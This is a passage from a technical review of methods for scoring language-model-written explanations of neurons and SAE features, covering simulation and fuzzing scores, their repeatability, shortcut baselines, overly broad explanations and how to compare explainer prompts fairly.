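Researchers have also changed the rule for marking tokens. Choi's team adjusted the threshold so that every prompt had at least three marked tokens. The code from Paulo's team marks tokens that reach 30% of the highest activation in the excerpt. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* replaces that rule with a fixed cut-off for each feature.

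OpenAI's layout also remained in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring neurons and SAE features, still offered a version of it called *np_token-act-pair-logits* in 2025. That May, Neuronpedia updated the prompt to instruct the explainer to be more concise and to leave out stock phrases such as "phrases related to". *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used both OpenAI's layout and Paulo's marked text as baselines for a new method.

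Some newer methods don't show the explainer any excerpts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain an SAE feature from the direction that represents it inside the subject model. But they trained it on Neuronpedia explanations, which other models had written from excerpts, and tested how often its explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version agreed on 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. As with AdaCS, the model could score well by repeating mistakes in the reference explanations.

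## What the scores can and cannot show

A neuron with a low simulation score may still be interpretable. When Lee and colleagues switched from the Original prompt to the Summary prompt, GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons rose by 30%, from 0.096 to 0.125, although nothing in GPT-2 XL had changed. Anyone relying on GPT-3.5 and the Original prompt would have underestimated how many neurons have a simple explanation.

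The prompt accounts for only a small part of the low scores, and the scores alone can't show how much of the rest is due to the explainer, the simulator or the neurons.

### Where the measures disagree

Lee's team used both simulation and human ratings on neurons with published scores above 0.35. On these neurons, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised one measure and lowered the other.

| Format | Change in average rating | Change in simulation score |
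|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.88 | −0.014 |
| Summary | +0.09 | −0.068 |
| Highlight | +0.22 | −0.037 |
| HS | +0.15 | −0.066 |
| AVHS | +0.47 | −0.058 |

The paper doesn't discuss this conflict, which appears only when the team's simulation results are compared with its ratings. The samples also differ, since the team simulated twice as many neurons for GPT-3.5 as for GPT-4 and rated fewer than it simulated for either. The fall for the Original prompt is only about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The fall for the Summary prompt is about ten standard errors, which the difference in samples is unlikely to explain. The fall is more surprising because the selection rule admitted only neurons that GPT-4 had already explained well.

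Either the simulation scores or the human ratings could be misleading. The simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, is closely related to the GPT-3.5 explainer and may have made better use of that explainer's wording than of GPT-4's. The raters could see GPT-4's published explanations, which may have raised their opinion of its new ones. On random neurons, GPT-4 did raise the Original prompt's score from 0.096 to 0.121, so a better explainer could improve the simulator's predictions at least some of the time.

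The simulation scores and the ratings also conflict, to a lesser extent, within the GPT-3.5 results. On the same kind of neuron, AVHS had a higher simulation score than Highlight (0.279 against 0.260), but the raters preferred Highlight (4.05 against 3.84). Both differences are more than two standard errors. Summary was the best format for GPT-3.5 and Original the worst on both measures, so the measures seem more trustworthy for large differences than for small ones.

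### Why the selected neurons scored lower the second time

The weaker simulator and the missing revision step probably don't fully explain why GPT-4's new explanations for the selected neurons averaged only 0.23 under Original. On random neurons, the average score fell by about a fifth. If the selected neurons' average had also fallen by a fifth, it would still have been at least 0.28.

Much of the remaining drop is probably regression to the mean. Suppose a neuron scores between 0.2 and 0.4 and averages 0.3 over many attempts. It passes a cut-off of 0.35 only on a lucky attempt, and its next score will probably be closer to 0.3. This effect is larger when scores are less repeatable.

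### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured repeatability directly. They explained and scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment. Then they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the collection of text, or corpus (general web text, Wikipedia or computer code, for example);
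- the random draw of ten excerpts from a feature's 100 most activating ones;
- the explainer (Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the explanation, using three paraphrases with the same meaning.

Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. If one feature scores 0.2 and then 0.8, while another scores 0.8 and then 0.2, the scores don't measure anything lasting about either feature, and the ICC is zero or below. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

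In each cell of this table, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation scores hardly changed when only the explanation's wording changed, which suggests that they depend on its meaning. Fuzzing did badly on this test. A low ICC across corpora isn't necessarily a fault, since a feature may behave differently in computer code than in an encyclopedia. But a new random sample from the same corpus shouldn't matter much, and the ICC for simulation was about zero even then.

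Simulation may not be quite that unreliable. The printed simulation prompt calls for one number per text, whereas OpenAI's method predicts one for every token. The average scores on Pythia-160M also varied widely across the five draws, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Random differences should mostly cancel out over more than 200 features, and Apertus-8B showed nearly the same pattern, so something systematic probably differed between the draws. The ICC counts such a shift as disagreement even if it affects every feature equally.

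However, a shared shift would leave the ranking of features unchanged, so it can't be the full explanation. Van der Ben's team found that the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

Chance variation in single scores matters less for Lee and colleagues, who compared averages over hundreds of neurons. It makes an average less precise, but the standard errors already account for that. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether one particular neuron is well explained. Van der Ben and colleagues also used one fixed explainer prompt, so they didn't test whether one format's advantage over another holds in a new draw.

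### What similar explanations reveal

Van der Ben and colleagues describe a feature that responded to algebra. All five draws led to nearly the same explanation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The first two scores came from explanations with the same printed wording, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions".

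AdaCS, the similarity measure that Lee's team developed, can't replace a simulation score, because it treats two almost identical explanations as equally good even when their simulation scores are 0.73 and −0.18. This example doesn't show that AdaCS is the worse measure, though. The problem is more likely to be the simulation score, and there is some justification for rating such similar explanations equally.

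Another feature raises a more serious problem for AdaCS. Depending on the corpus, the explainer described it as responding to titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions or assembly code. These explanations have almost nothing in common, yet their average cosine similarity was 0.81. van der Ben's team used a different embedding model from Lee's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but AdaCS averages of 0.82 to 0.90 may be closer to the bottom of the usable scale than they appear.

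### A rule that ignores the explanation

A perfectly repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined how high a simulation score can get without any explanation. For each of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, Chen took the ten scoring excerpts and predicted activity on every token of the first five and none on the rest. This rule averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

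The rule works because OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first and the five random ones after them. Suppose that a neuron activates equally on six tokens in each top excerpt and on nothing else. That makes 30 active tokens and 610 inactive ones. The rule predicts activity on half of all the tokens, including all 30 active ones, and its correlation with the true activations works out as

r = √(30/610) ≈ 0.22

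This is about the average that Chen found, and it would be the same whatever the neuron responded to.

Chen's result shows that an average of 0.16 or 0.2 on this kind of test isn't impressive by itself. It doesn't show that GPT-4 cheated, because Chen came up with the rule after looking at the data, while GPT-4 simulated each excerpt without knowing the order. GPT-4 also predicted which tokens within an excerpt were active, with a within-excerpt correlation of 0.143. The rule can't do this because it gives every token in an excerpt the same value.

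Fuzzing has a similar weakness. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, 91% of the activating passages had their strongest token exactly in the middle. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the marks on non-activating passages are placed randomly. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of where they are, reached 0.969.

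It is less clear whether such shortcuts change which features score highest. Chen scored 49 SAE features both on passages with the strongest token in the middle and on passages cut at random points. Scores were lower on the randomly cut passages, but the rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen concluded that the test hadn't shown any harm to the rankings. The test was small, and it examined the position of the strongest token, not the order of OpenAI's excerpts.

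Lee and colleagues describe their scoring text only as unseen excerpts. They used OpenAI's scoring method and built on its code, so they probably used the same mix of top-activating and random excerpts, but they don't confirm this. If they did, the excerpts gave all five formats the same advantage, and comparing them would still be fair unless some formats led to broader explanations than others.

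### Explanations that are too broad

Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, who worked on the prompt study, later examined this problem with a third researcher, Yan. Their paper, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), proposes two sanity checks for any measure of explanation quality. Each check starts from the correct description of a neuron and a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing labels test removes half of those inputs at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the description too broad. A measure passes if it gives a lower score in both cases for more than 90% of neurons.

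Pearson correlation, the formula behind the simulation score, did very well when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, but much worse when they used a mixture of top and random inputs.

| Sampling | Score fell for descriptions that were too narrow | Score fell for descriptions that were too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 99% | 100% |
| Top and random | 88% | 60% |

In a second experiment, the team used neurons whose function it already knew and checked whether correct explanations scored above incorrect ones. Evenly sampled correlation was the best measure tested, scoring 0.88 out of a perfect 1. Correlation scored 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. The top-and-random mixture had 50 inputs, far fewer than the 640 tokens in OpenAI's sets, so the exact failure rates may not apply to those sets.

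Huang and colleagues give an example of how an overly broad explanation can score well. A neuron activates only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the scoring text, which in practice means in one of the five random excerpts. If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the five contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

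Even sampling would solve this problem, but it takes far more text and would make simulation even more expensive.

### Error rates and causal effects

To find such mistakes without reading large amounts of text, Huang and colleagues designed their own tests. They took 300 of the neurons whose explanations had published OpenAI scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit it. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fit the explanation.

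The neuron activated on 64% of the text that fitted its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the text that activated the neuron (recall). One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about a class on Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

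These results are worrying because the neurons had some of the best scores in the model. But the test was strict, because it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest responses. Huang's team also found almost no relation between its results and OpenAI's scores, with a correlation of −0.1. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because all 300 lay between 0.8 and 1. Scores that don't distinguish very good explanations from good ones can still identify bad ones.

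Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replace the activation of a neuron that supposedly represents years with its activation from a sentence about a different year. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, its answer should change. They found little or no causal effect for the explanations they tested.

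One reason may be that GPT-2 XL spreads a concept over many neurons, so changing one makes little difference. An explanation could then correctly describe when a neuron activates but be of little use for changing the model's behaviour. The simulation score measures only how well the explanation describes the neuron's activation. Puri and colleagues designed *FADE* to measure several aspects of an explanation separately. Van der Ben's team, whose four measures each failed under different conditions, agrees that no single measure is enough.

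### Evidence that the scores mean something

Despite these problems, the scores do depend on the explanations. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Chen gave the simulator explanations that belonged to other neurons. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, and the test used the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The average score fell from 0.197 with the right explanations to 0.017 with shuffled ones. If the scores came only from how the excerpts were chosen, shuffling the explanations would have made no difference.

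The same thing happened on ordinary text cut at random points, where Chen tested 49 SAE features:

| Simulator | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Chen didn't repeat this test with GPT-4 or the simulator Lee's team used, but both probably use the explanation too, since an 8-billion-parameter model does.

The scores also agree fairly well with people's judgments. Paulo and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of the same explanations using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered. The correlation was 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing. Fuzzing's good result is hard to reconcile with its poor repeatability in van der Ben's experiments, where even a paraphrase changed the scores. The two studies used different models and versions of the test, so the quality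 of a fuzzing score may depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

With a rank correlation of 0.6, many individual scores can be wrong, but the errors partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of neurons. The averages therefore support Lee et al.'s finding for GPT-3.5, where the gain was large and the human ratings agreed. They are little help in comparing the formats on GPT-4, where the difference was less than 0.01.

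### What a fair comparison of prompts needs

A better test would give every format the same neurons and scoring text, then compare the scores neuron by neuron. With Lee et al.'s GPT-4 results, the standard error of the difference between two formats could be as high as 0.0078 if their scores were unrelated. If the two formats' scores had a correlation of 0.8 across neurons, pairing them would reduce this to 0.0035, and the test could detect gains of about 0.007 instead of 0.016. The researchers should also choose the neurons at random, or at least without using scores from one of the formats.

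They should repeat the test with several draws of excerpts, since a single draw could favor one format by chance. Each draw requires new explanations and scores. Comparing Original and Summary on 1,000 neurons with GPT-4 and five draws would cost about $500 for explanations and $160 for scoring at the 2023 prices estimated earlier.

For another $32, Lee et al. could score each format once with its explanations shuffled among the neurons. If a format's explanations score well even on the wrong neurons, the explanations are probably too broad, and that part of the score shouldn't count in the format's favour.

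The researchers need a second measure that doesn't share the weaknesses of simulation. Testing each explanation on sentences written to fit it, as in Huang's study, would catch overly broad explanations that top-and-random sets miss. Human ratings would also help, as long as the raters hadn't helped design the prompts and couldn't see GPT-4's earlier explanations.
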